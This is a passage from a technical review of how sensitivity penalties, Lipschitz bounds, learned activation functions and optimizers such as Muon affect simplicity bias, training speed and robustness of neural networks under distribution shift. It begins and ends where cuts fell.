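| Training method | Accuracy on MNIST | Jacobian norm on MNIST | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
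| No regularizer | 98.9% | 32.9 | 80.4% |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 81.9% |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 83.3% |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 81.3% |
| All three regularizers | 99.1% | 1.2 | 85.7% |

The Jacobian penalty alone raised accuracy on USPS by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Weight decay raised it by 2.9 points, although it left the network four times as sensitive. If low sensitivity were the main cause of good transfer, the Jacobian penalty should have helped more than weight decay. Combining all three regularizers worked best, but Hoffman and colleagues don't report results for the other two together, so the Jacobian penalty's contribution to the combination is unknown.

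This fits the weak link that Taori and colleagues found between robustness to artificial disturbances and robustness to natural shifts. Adversarial training, which also makes a network less sensitive to small changes to its input, even lowered the accuracy of their ResNet-50 models on neighbouring video frames.

Some results are more encouraging. For example, the Jacobian penalty improved performance on BAR in experiments by Teney and colleagues, but the gain depended on choosing the best classifier by its accuracy on the shifted images.

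*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports gains for a vision transformer on corrupted images and five out-of-distribution benchmarks. Its regularizer penalizes the model when a geometric transformation, such as a sideways shift, changes which parts of the image the decision depends on. In one example, such a shift moves an ordinary network's attention from a motorcycle to the road, while the regularized network's attention stays on the motorcycle. The method is related to a sensitivity penalty, but it constrains the evidence behind an answer as well as the answer, so the results only indirectly support penalties on sensitivity alone.

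### Shortcuts and the least sensitive rule

Vasudeva and colleagues used an experiment with artificial text to show how a preference for low sensitivity can help or hurt under correlation shift. Each 50-token sequence belonged to one of two classes. A network could classify it by a special token that appeared only in that class, or by a majority vote among a larger group of common tokens. Both rules fit the training data perfectly.

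In one version, the special token appeared three times, and the vote among the common tokens was three to two. Changing one common token could overturn the vote, but changing one copy of the special token left two others in place. The special-token rule was therefore less sensitive, and a small network with one attention layer learned it. When the researchers replaced the special tokens with those of the other class at test time, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

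In the other version, the special token appeared only once, and the vote was twelve to five. No single change could overturn the vote, so following the vote was now the less sensitive rule. The network learned this rule and remained accurate when the special token changed. In both versions, the network learned the rule with more redundancy, which made it reliable only when the redundant tokens still predicted the label at test time.

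The network in this experiment had no sensitivity penalty, but adding one would presumably strengthen its preference for redundant features. That would help little if the shortcut is the more redundant feature. For example, a hospital's name might appear in several places on a scan, while the only sign of disease is one small shadow.

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) avoids this by penalizing sensitivity to particular features. It first represents each image as a list of numbers that ideally describe separate properties, such as colour and shape. During training, it adds the strongest noise to the numbers that look like shortcuts, which acts like a Jacobian penalty mostly on those features.

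The targeted penalty was much more reliable than ordinary training on coloured digits whose colour predicted the label. When colour matched the label in every training image, ordinary training scored 0 percent on the shifted test. With the penalty, accuracy never fell below 70 percent however strongly colour predicted the label in training, even though the settings stayed the same. But when colour was uninformative in training, accuracy on unshifted images was 69 percent with the penalty and 74 percent without it.

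On the collages of Teney and colleagues, by contrast, a uniform Jacobian penalty left the networks as dependent on the digits as before. A sensitivity penalty can evidently help with correlation shift, but only if there is some basis for choosing which sensitivity to remove. That choice requires guessing which features are shortcuts, and a wrong guess would suppress a feature that the network needs.

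### Stability penalties for fine-tuning language models

Evidence for language models is mostly about ordinary accuracy. Developers adapt BERT, an early pretrained language model, to a task by training it further on labelled examples. The results of this *fine-tuning* can vary a lot from one run to the next. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021) describes a regularizer that makes each layer less sensitive to noise in its input, which reduced this variation and raised the average and best scores.

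A follow-up, *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), explains how to apply the penalty across a transformer. The method adds noise to the representation at one layer and penalizes the resulting changes in the layers above. The paper also considers noise that keeps representations close to those of real data, so that the model doesn't have to be stable on inputs it would never encounter.

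This method differs from the similarly named noise stability regularizer of Haris and colleagues, which replaces whole tokens and compares the final probabilities. The fine-tuning penalty doesn't reward confidence, because a model that always gives every answer the same probability has no differences to penalize. Its success is therefore evidence that stability itself helps, at least in fine-tuning. But better and more consistent scores on standard language benchmarks show ordinary generalization, not how these models would do under distribution shift.

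### Experiments that also bear on speed

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) found both faster training and greater robustness with a Jacobian penalty on a *world model*, a network that predicts how an environment will change so that an agent can learn or plan from the predictions. Agents with the penalized model earned higher rewards in every test with disturbed images, which are a corruption shift. They also did better in most tests where the environment behaved differently than in training. This is closest to a support shift, although the correct predictions change too. The rewards are averages over five trials.

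In another test, the part of the network that converts images into internal states had errors during training, and the penalized model converged significantly faster.

The two benefits might come together here because a world model feeds its own predictions back in to predict further ahead, so an early error can grow. An error multiplied by 1.1 at each step is almost seven times as large after 20 steps, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to about an eighth of its size. A smaller Jacobian keeps this multiplier down, both for errors during training and for disturbances afterwards. An image classifier makes each prediction in a single pass, so the result may not carry over to it.

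Vasudeva and colleagues tracked sensitivity in networks that grok, though they don't claim that their penalty speeds up training. While a transformer learned addition modulo 113, its accuracy on held-out sums stayed low until about epoch 9,800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its sensitivity had been falling steadily since epoch 3,000, so the model was making progress before its accuracy improved. On the parity of 4 bits out of 40, sensitivity instead rose before accuracy did and settled at 0.1, the correct value because flipping any of those 4 bits always changes the answer.

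The difference comes partly from the type of noise. For addition, Vasudeva and colleagues added a little noise to the numbers' internal representations, which leaves each number recognizable and the correct sum unchanged. For parity, they flipped bits, and flipping a relevant bit changes the correct answer. Falling sensitivity is a sign of progress when the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged, and otherwise a sign of trouble.

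The penalty may also make good solutions easier to find. When Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of trained ViT-small models, 53 percent of predictions changed in the model trained without the penalty and 40 percent in the model trained with it. A solution that tolerates changes to its parameters occupies a wider region of parameter space, which fits Hahn and Rofin's explanation of why transformers struggle with sensitive functions. This is at most weak evidence about training speed, because Vasudeva and colleagues tested the models only after training.

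### When a model is too insensitive

The main objection to all these penalties is that some changes to an input should change the answer. A few added strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a network that is insensitive to small changes may still classify it as a 3. Suppose two images with different correct labels are a distance d apart, and a network keeps the same answer within a distance r of each image. If r is more than d/2, the two regions overlap, so the network must give both images the same answer and get at least one of them wrong.

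Ordinary robustness tests are poorly suited to catching this mistake. A network passes if its answer stays the same after an image is disturbed, because the correct label is assumed to stay the same too. A network that ignored every disturbance would therefore lose no accuracy, even if it also ignored the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. A fair test would need to include some pairs of similar inputs with different labels.

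In language, one word can reverse the answer, as in "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children." *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses an extreme case called the path-star task. The model receives a description of several paths that all start from one point, along with a target at the end of one of them, and has to write out the path to that target. Changing the one token that names the target changes the whole answer. A model that was insensitive to this token could not do the task, although it might be stable under random changes to most of the other tokens.

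The low sensitivity that Vasudeva and colleagues found in text transformers is also hard to interpret. They scale each token's numbers to a standard size, then add noise with a variance of 15. The noise is almost four times as large as the signal, so it nearly erases the token. The RoBERTa model on MRPC changed its answer in only about one in 500 such trials. It may draw on evidence from the whole sentence, but it may instead overlook words that matter, since even a model that always answered "same meaning" would have a sensitivity of zero.

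Transformers may be particularly prone to this problem because they tend to be insensitive even without a penalty. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random parameters mostly compute very low-sensitivity functions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, when the input is long enough, a randomly initialized transformer has some inputs on which no single change affects the answer.

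Transformers can learn a function that copies the first bit at practical input lengths, even though this theory, taken at face value, implies that they should be effectively unable to, because changing that bit always changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin note that earlier theory also made such functions look harder than they are, and that layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values, helps transformers get around the limit. So the built-in bias makes it easier to penalize sensitivity too much, but it doesn't stop a transformer from relying on one decisive token.

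A coefficient, λ, sets the strength of a sensitivity penalty. Hoffman and colleagues tried a range of values and found that stronger penalties generally made networks more robust but reduced accuracy on clean images by varying amounts. They could typically double the size of the disturbance needed to fool a network without losing much clean accuracy. They suggest choosing λ according to how much noise developers expect.

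This answer works well when the developer knows what kind of noise to expect and has realistic examples to test on. It works less well for unexpected shifts. Clean accuracy will show that a penalty is too strong only if the test data include enough cases where a small change to the input matters. If one question in a thousand depends on the word "not", a model could get all of those wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

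Tuning λ also can't fix a penalty that treats every change alike. In the drug example, a misspelling of "children" should not change the answer, while the word "not" should reverse it, but a single value of λ makes the model less sensitive to both. Choosing the disturbances carefully is therefore at least as important as choosing the penalty's strength. A penalty based on noise that leaves a word recognizable is safer than one based on replacing the word with a random one, which is what the regularizer of Haris and colleagues uses.

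### Confidence and calibration

The Jacobian penalty tends to make a network less confident, even if none of its answers change, because the network can shrink its Jacobian just by scaling down its scores. With two classes, reducing the gap between the scores from 4 to 2 lowers the confidence from 98 to 88 percent.

This could improve calibration under distribution shift, where accuracy usually drops. If a network is right on 98 percent of clean images and 88 percent of blurred ones, halving its scores would make it well calibrated on the blurred images but underconfident on the clean ones. The noise stability regularizer of Haris and colleagues could have the opposite effect, because it rewards confident answers.

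There is little evidence for either prediction. Vasudeva et al. and Hoffman et al. measure accuracy, not calibration, and published measurements of calibration under distribution shift are hard to find for penalties like theirs. A useful experiment would compare the networks' confidence with their accuracy on clean and shifted data. It would also include an ordinary network whose scores are scaled down after training, since that takes almost no computation and may have the same effect.

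## Robustness compared across faster and slower ways of training

Few studies of simplicity regularizers measure both training speed and reliability. Experiments with other ways of making networks learn faster, or learn simpler functions, provide indirect evidence, but they show no consistent link between speed and reliability. The clearest example is Muon, an optimizer (a rule for updating a network's parameters) that has become popular because it trains networks quickly. In small experiments, it also weakens their simplicity bias, which makes them more reliable on some data and less on other data.

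### Comparing runs at the same step

A network that learns faster has usually learned more by the time training stops, and this alone can make it look more robust. The table uses invented numbers to compare ordinary training with two faster methods, A and B. In this example, each extra point of accuracy without shift in ordinary training brings another 1.25 points of accuracy under shift.

| Run | Steps | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Accuracy under shift predicted from ordinary accuracy | Effective robustness |
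|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10,000 | 80% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Ordinary training, continued | 20,000 | 88% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Method A | 10,000 | 88% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Method B | 10,000 | 88% | 71% | 75% | −4 points |

After 10,000 steps, method A is 10 points more accurate under shift than ordinary training. But ordinary training reaches the same accuracy after another 10,000 steps, so method A saves time without adding any effective robustness. Method B also beats ordinary training after 10,000 steps, by 6 points, even though it does 4 points worse under shift than its accuracy on unshifted data predicts. These gains are useful to a developer who can train for only 10,000 steps, but they may disappear with longer training.

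Comparing runs at equal ordinary accuracy avoids this problem, but the comparison gets harder when accuracy is near 100 percent. A network with 99.9 percent accuracy makes a tenth as many mistakes as one with 99 percent, so the two may be at quite different stages of training despite their similar scores.

Another way to measure robustness is to track how quickly accuracy falls as a shift grows. Friedman and Chowers (2024) did this in *Control+Shift*, using an image generator that turns lists of random numbers into pictures. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of the possible lists, then tested them on pictures from regions that overlapped it less and less. If 70 percent of a test region lies inside the training region, this support shift has an intensity of 0.3. The pictures still look much the same to people.

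Training on randomly altered copies of the images raised ordinary accuracy in every model Friedman and Chowers tested, and also made accuracy fall more slowly as the shift grew. Doubling the training set barely changed the robustness of a ResNet-20. Convolutional networks tended to be more robust than other architectures, but vision transformers did better on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so a ranking from one kind of shift may not hold for another. They didn't compare faster and slower training, but their approach would suit such a comparison.

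### How Muon changes the order of learning

Most of a network's parameters are in matrices. For each one, gradient descent computes a matrix of proposed changes, G, which is a combination of separate directions with different strengths:

G = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U and V give the directions, and S contains their strengths. Gradient descent moves the parameters further in the stronger directions, while Muon replaces G with U Vᵀ (in practice, a fast approximation of it) so that the parameters move equally far in every direction.

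*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon in linear networks, which have several layers but can only compute linear functions. Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1. Gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, so the weak pattern takes four times as long as the strong one. In between, the network has learned only the strong pattern, and its loss hardly changes for a while. The simplified Muon learns both patterns at the same rate. The time it needs is proportional to √s, so it finishes the weak pattern first, in half the time the strong one takes.

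Muon speeds up training by skipping the stages at which a network has learned only the strongest patterns. Those stages are a form of simplicity bias, because the network's solution starts simple and becomes more complicated only gradually. Muon therefore weakens a simplicity bias, whereas the regularizer of Haris and colleagues, which also sped up training, rewarded simplicity. So we can't infer from a method's speed whether it favours simple functions.

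"Simple" has a different meaning in this theory, though. A function built from few patterns needn't have low average sensitivity or high noise stability.

### Weak and strong shortcuts

Muon's effect on reliability depends on how strong the shortcut is. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to every handwritten digit in MNIST, using a different position for each label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images with either Muon or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

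The pixel was then moved so that it indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD predicted the digit shown in the image more often than the one indicated by the pixel, while the network trained with Muon did the opposite. Training the SGD network ten times longer didn't change which one it predicted more often.

Both networks had learned both features. A simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer of either network could identify the digit or the pixel perfectly. The choice of optimizer changed how much each feature influenced the network's answer, so a test that only checks whether a network has learned the right feature could miss the difference.

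The advantage shifted from SGD to Muon as the pixel became brighter. SGD learns stronger patterns faster, which helps when the pixel is faint and the digit is the stronger pattern. When the pixel is very bright, SGD learns the shortcut faster, while Muon still learns both features at similar rates. The same shift occurred when only 90 or 95 percent of training images contained the pixel.

For this comparison, Dragutinović and colleagues used each optimizer's best accuracy on shifted images at any point in training. A developer without shifted images wouldn't know when to stop, so the accuracy they get could be lower.

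In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99 percent of the time. They compared Muon with two other optimizers, one that uses the gradient's direction but ignores its overall size, and one that uses only the sign of each entry. All three networks were almost perfect on digits with the usual colours, but the one trained with Muon was more accurate on digits with the opposite colours, especially early in training.

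These results fit the experiment with the bright pixel. Colour fills a large part of the image, and Vasudeva and colleagues found that the strongest patterns in the data corresponded to colour and weaker ones to the digit's shape. Colour was therefore a strong shortcut, which is the case where Muon should help. The two studies use different baselines, however. The coloured-digit comparison doesn't include plain SGD, so the studies don't show whether Muon's advantage over SGD would be larger or smaller than its advantage over these two optimizers.

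### Does the advantage last?

Muon's advantage early in training could be an example of the fixed-budget problem. Vasudeva and colleagues examined this in a linear model whose training data contain some classes more often than others. For each class, gradient descent and simplified Muon end at the same value, a, but approach it differently:

gradient descent: a·(1 − e^(−ηst))

simplified Muon: ηt, until it reaches a

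Here t is the number of steps, η is the learning rate and s is the strength of the class's pattern in the inputs, which is greater for common classes. In one of the paper's examples, three classes make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the data, and the learning rate is 0.01. The formulas give the number of steps each method needs to reach 90 percent of the final value.

| Share of the training data | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon |
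|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 370 steps | 72 steps |
| 30% | about 540 steps | 64 steps |
| 20% | about 710 steps | 55 steps |

The totals for the two methods aren't directly comparable, because the same learning rate produces steps of different lengths. The order in which they learn the classes is more informative. Gradient descent learns the rarest class last, while simplified Muon learns it first.

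In this theory, Muon's advantage is temporary, because both methods reach the same solution if they run long enough. But in a simulation with 20 classes, Vasudeva and colleagues found that simplified Muon, stopped early, was more accurate on its worst class than two competing methods were at any stopping point, so more steps would not have let those methods catch up.

A similar pattern appeared with real photographs. When some CIFAR classes had 20 times as many training images as others, the three optimizers had similar accuracy on the common classes, but Muon was more accurate on the rare ones. This matters when a class that was rare in training becomes common in use, which is another form of distribution shift. The result is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the experiments included no feature designed to mislead the network.

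### Unseen combinations

A faster optimizer may also fail to learn a rule that covers cases absent from the training data. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input sources and seven outputs. Each source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and each number has the same answer for every source and output. The training data contained only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs.

A linear network trained with SGD and one trained with Simplified Muon both fit the 14 training pairs perfectly, so a fixed training budget doesn't explain why they differed on the other 35 pairs. The SGD network gave the right answers for those pairs, while the Muon network did poorly. The shared layer in the SGD network had an effective rank of about 4, meaning it used about four directions, as many as the task needs. The Muon network's shared layer used many more.

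The likely reason is that a shared rule grows faster under gradient descent, because all 14 pairs contribute to its gradient, while only one pair contributes to the gradient for a single-pair rule. Muon largely removes this advantage by updating strong and weak directions equally.

A preference for simple functions led transformers to the wrong answer when Abbe and colleagues left a combination of bits out of training. The same preference helps in the task with seven sources because the simplest rule that fits the training pairs is also correct for the unseen ones.

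Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. With a skip of 3, a sequence might begin 1, 4, 7, 2. The training data contained skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and they tested a skip of −2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted the −2 sequences almost as well as those with a skip of 2, while the one trained with Muon did much worse.

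This result depends heavily on the set-up. SGD also failed on the new skip when the researchers changed the loss from squared error to cross-entropy, when they added layer normalization, and when they added the feed-forward layers that normally come between attention layers. Standard language models use all three, so the experiment is weak evidence that Muon makes them less reliable.

The comparison between optimizers also can't isolate the order of learning as the cause, because changing the optimizer changes much else about training. A follow-up experiment comes closer by keeping the optimizer the same. AdamW, another widely used optimizer, also failed on the new skip, but it did better when the researchers let it update only part of the network at first and gradually added the rest, which restored a simple-to-complicated order. The success varied a lot with the learning rate, though, and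 they couldn't apply this method to Muon. Presenting the skips to Muon in a gradual order didn't help, and neither did stronger weight decay.

### Batch size and simplicity bias

Even if Muon weakens simplicity bias in theory, it may not do so in every training run. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) argues that random variation between small batches can restore the bias.

Without noise, Muon treats a weak direction just like a strong one. With noise, a weak direction often points the wrong way, so some of its steps cancel out. If a direction has strength g and the noise has a typical size of σ, the average step is

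erf(g / (√2·σ))

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows from 0. If two directions have strengths of 0.1σ and 0.2σ, the average steps are about 0.08 and 0.16. The stronger direction moves twice as fast, as it would with gradient descent. If the strengths are 2σ and 4σ, the averages are 0.95 and almost exactly 1, so the two directions move at nearly the same rate.

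The theory covers linear networks and assumes a simple kind of noise. It predicts that Muon will learn strong patterns sooner and that the delays will grow with the number of layers, but the predicted delays are shorter than those in the experiments. Jacobs and Burkholz confirmed the basic effect in a small matrix problem, where Muon learned the patterns together when it used all the data at once and one by one with small batches.

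The effect was much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Quadrupling the batch size raised the sum of the effective ranks of its weight matrices from 42,928 to 43,182, or about 0.6 percent. This increase was well outside the reported variation, but it may make little practical difference. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the matrix that determines attention rose by about 42 percent from the smallest batch to the largest. Larger batches also tended to lower ordinary accuracy.

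These measurements cover effective rank and ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether small batches make models trained with Muon more reliable under distribution shift. Any such gain could come with slower training, because large batches let developers divide the work of each step among many chips. The fastest settings might therefore also weaken simplicity bias the most.

Low batch noise may explain part of the result with the circle of eight numbers. Five skips and eight starting points give 40 different training sequences, and each batch contained 512 sequences. Batches therefore held about 13 copies of each sequence on average, so the gradient would have varied little from one batch to the next. This explanation works less well for the images with a bright pixel, because those batches contained only 64 images.

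### Learned activation functions

Changing a network's activation function can alter its simplicity bias without changing the optimizer. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search automatically for better functions. Their method repeatedly trains a new network with the current function, measures its loss on validation data and adjusts the function's shape to lower that loss.

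One measure of a network's complexity is the sum of every rise and fall in its output along a straight line from one training example to another. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, the total is 1. If it rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again, the total is 3. This also measures sensitivity, but only for inputs between training examples.

For image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, which suggests that the usual simplicity bias suits this task. They helped much more when the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten labels. In that task, more complex networks were also more accurate.

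On 16 tabular datasets, such as records of house prices or credit, networks with ReLU generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The simplest networks were the most accurate on some of these datasets, while more complex ones were more accurate on others. A regularizer that rewards simplicity could therefore lower accuracy on some datasets even without distribution shift.

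The learned activation functions also sped up grokking. On addition modulo 27, a network with a learned function reached high held-out accuracy about ten times as fast as one with ReLU. The function looked like a sine wave, which suits modular addition because the answers repeat in a cycle. The speed-up more plausibly came from this better match between the network and the task than from a stronger preference for simple functions.

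Finding the function requires training many networks from scratch, and the tenfold speed-up doesn't include that compute. Reusing the function would spread the compute over more runs. This seems possible, since Teney and colleagues found that functions learned for one algorithmic task often helped with others. But some of the faster networks lost accuracy on held-out data if training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked stayed accurate.

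Fast grokking on this task is also little evidence of how well a network handles support shift. Each number has its own input unit in these networks. If researchers left every sum containing a 5 out of the training data, the prediction loss would never adjust the weights from the unit for 5. The network's answers to those sums would depend on those weights' random starting values, however quickly it had learned the other sums.

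Teney and colleagues tested correlation shift separately, using collages of a digit and a photograph like those in the earlier work on planted shortcuts. A network with ReLU again relied on the digit alone. An activation function optimized for the photograph made the network rely more on the photograph, but the network was still less accurate on photographs than one trained with uninformative digits.

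The network also depended more on the digit as training went on, so stopping early made it more reliable in this case. The search for the function needed shifted data in advance, because it used validation collages in which only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues don't claim to have solved distribution shift, and they don't test whether a function that speeds up grokking also reduces reliance on shortcuts. They show the two benefits with different functions on different tasks.

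### Limits on a transformer's sensitivity

A stricter alternative to a sensitivity penalty is to limit how much the output can ever change. A network f has a *Lipschitz bound* of K if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

size of f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≤ K × size of x₁ − x₂

If a classifier's highest score leads the next by 3 points, and no score can change by more than 10 points per unit of change in the input, the lead can shrink by at most 20 points per unit. The answer therefore can't change until the input has moved by at least 0.15 units. This is true of any input with a 3-point lead, even one far from the training data, although the answer may be wrong.

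A small bound isn't enough by itself, because scaling down all the scores shrinks the lead as much as the bound.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout training by restricting the size of the weight matrices after each step. On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss after 2,000 steps than a published baseline did after 5,000. But the faster training can't be attributed to the bound alone, because the bounded model used Muon while the baseline used AdamW, and the researchers warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

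They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Their baseline came from a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so it was well tuned for speed.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Strict limit | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Loose limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
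| Looser limit, longer training | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model with a useful bound was far less accurate than the baseline, and the model that matched the baseline needed four times as many tokens. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives no practical protection, since a tiny change in the input could still change the output enormously. The model's real sensitivity is probably much lower, because the bound combines the worst case for every layer. On one large batch of text, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

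The cap may not be responsible for all the lost speed. Newhouse and colleagues also removed layer normalization and changed the attention mechanism and the connections between layers, because the standard versions don't allow a bound. Training with the cap and these changes was slower than the baseline, but the altered model failed to train at all without limits on the weights.

The robustness tests covered only small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two networks, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,619, were each right on about 45 percent of unaltered images. Under adversarial attack, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the permitted changes grew. Since both did equally well on unaltered images, the difference isn't a by-product of one having learned more. But adversarial robustness is at most weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts, such as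 a new camera.

The two classifiers differed in their training as well as their bounds. The more robust one used Muon with a cap on its weights, and the other used AdamW with weight decay. Separating the effect of the optimizer from that of the choice between a cap and weight decay would take at least two more networks, one trained with Muon and weight decay and one with AdamW and a cap.

The choice of optimizer could well matter. Across 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare, Newhouse and colleagues found that Muon reached both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. A network trained with Muon can therefore be simpler than one trained with AdamW, as measured by the Lipschitz bound. But in the task with seven sources, simplified Muon produced a network with a higher effective rank than SGD did, making it more complicated by that measure. Whether a faster optimizer gives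 up simplicity thus depends on how simplicity is measured and which optimizer it is compared with.
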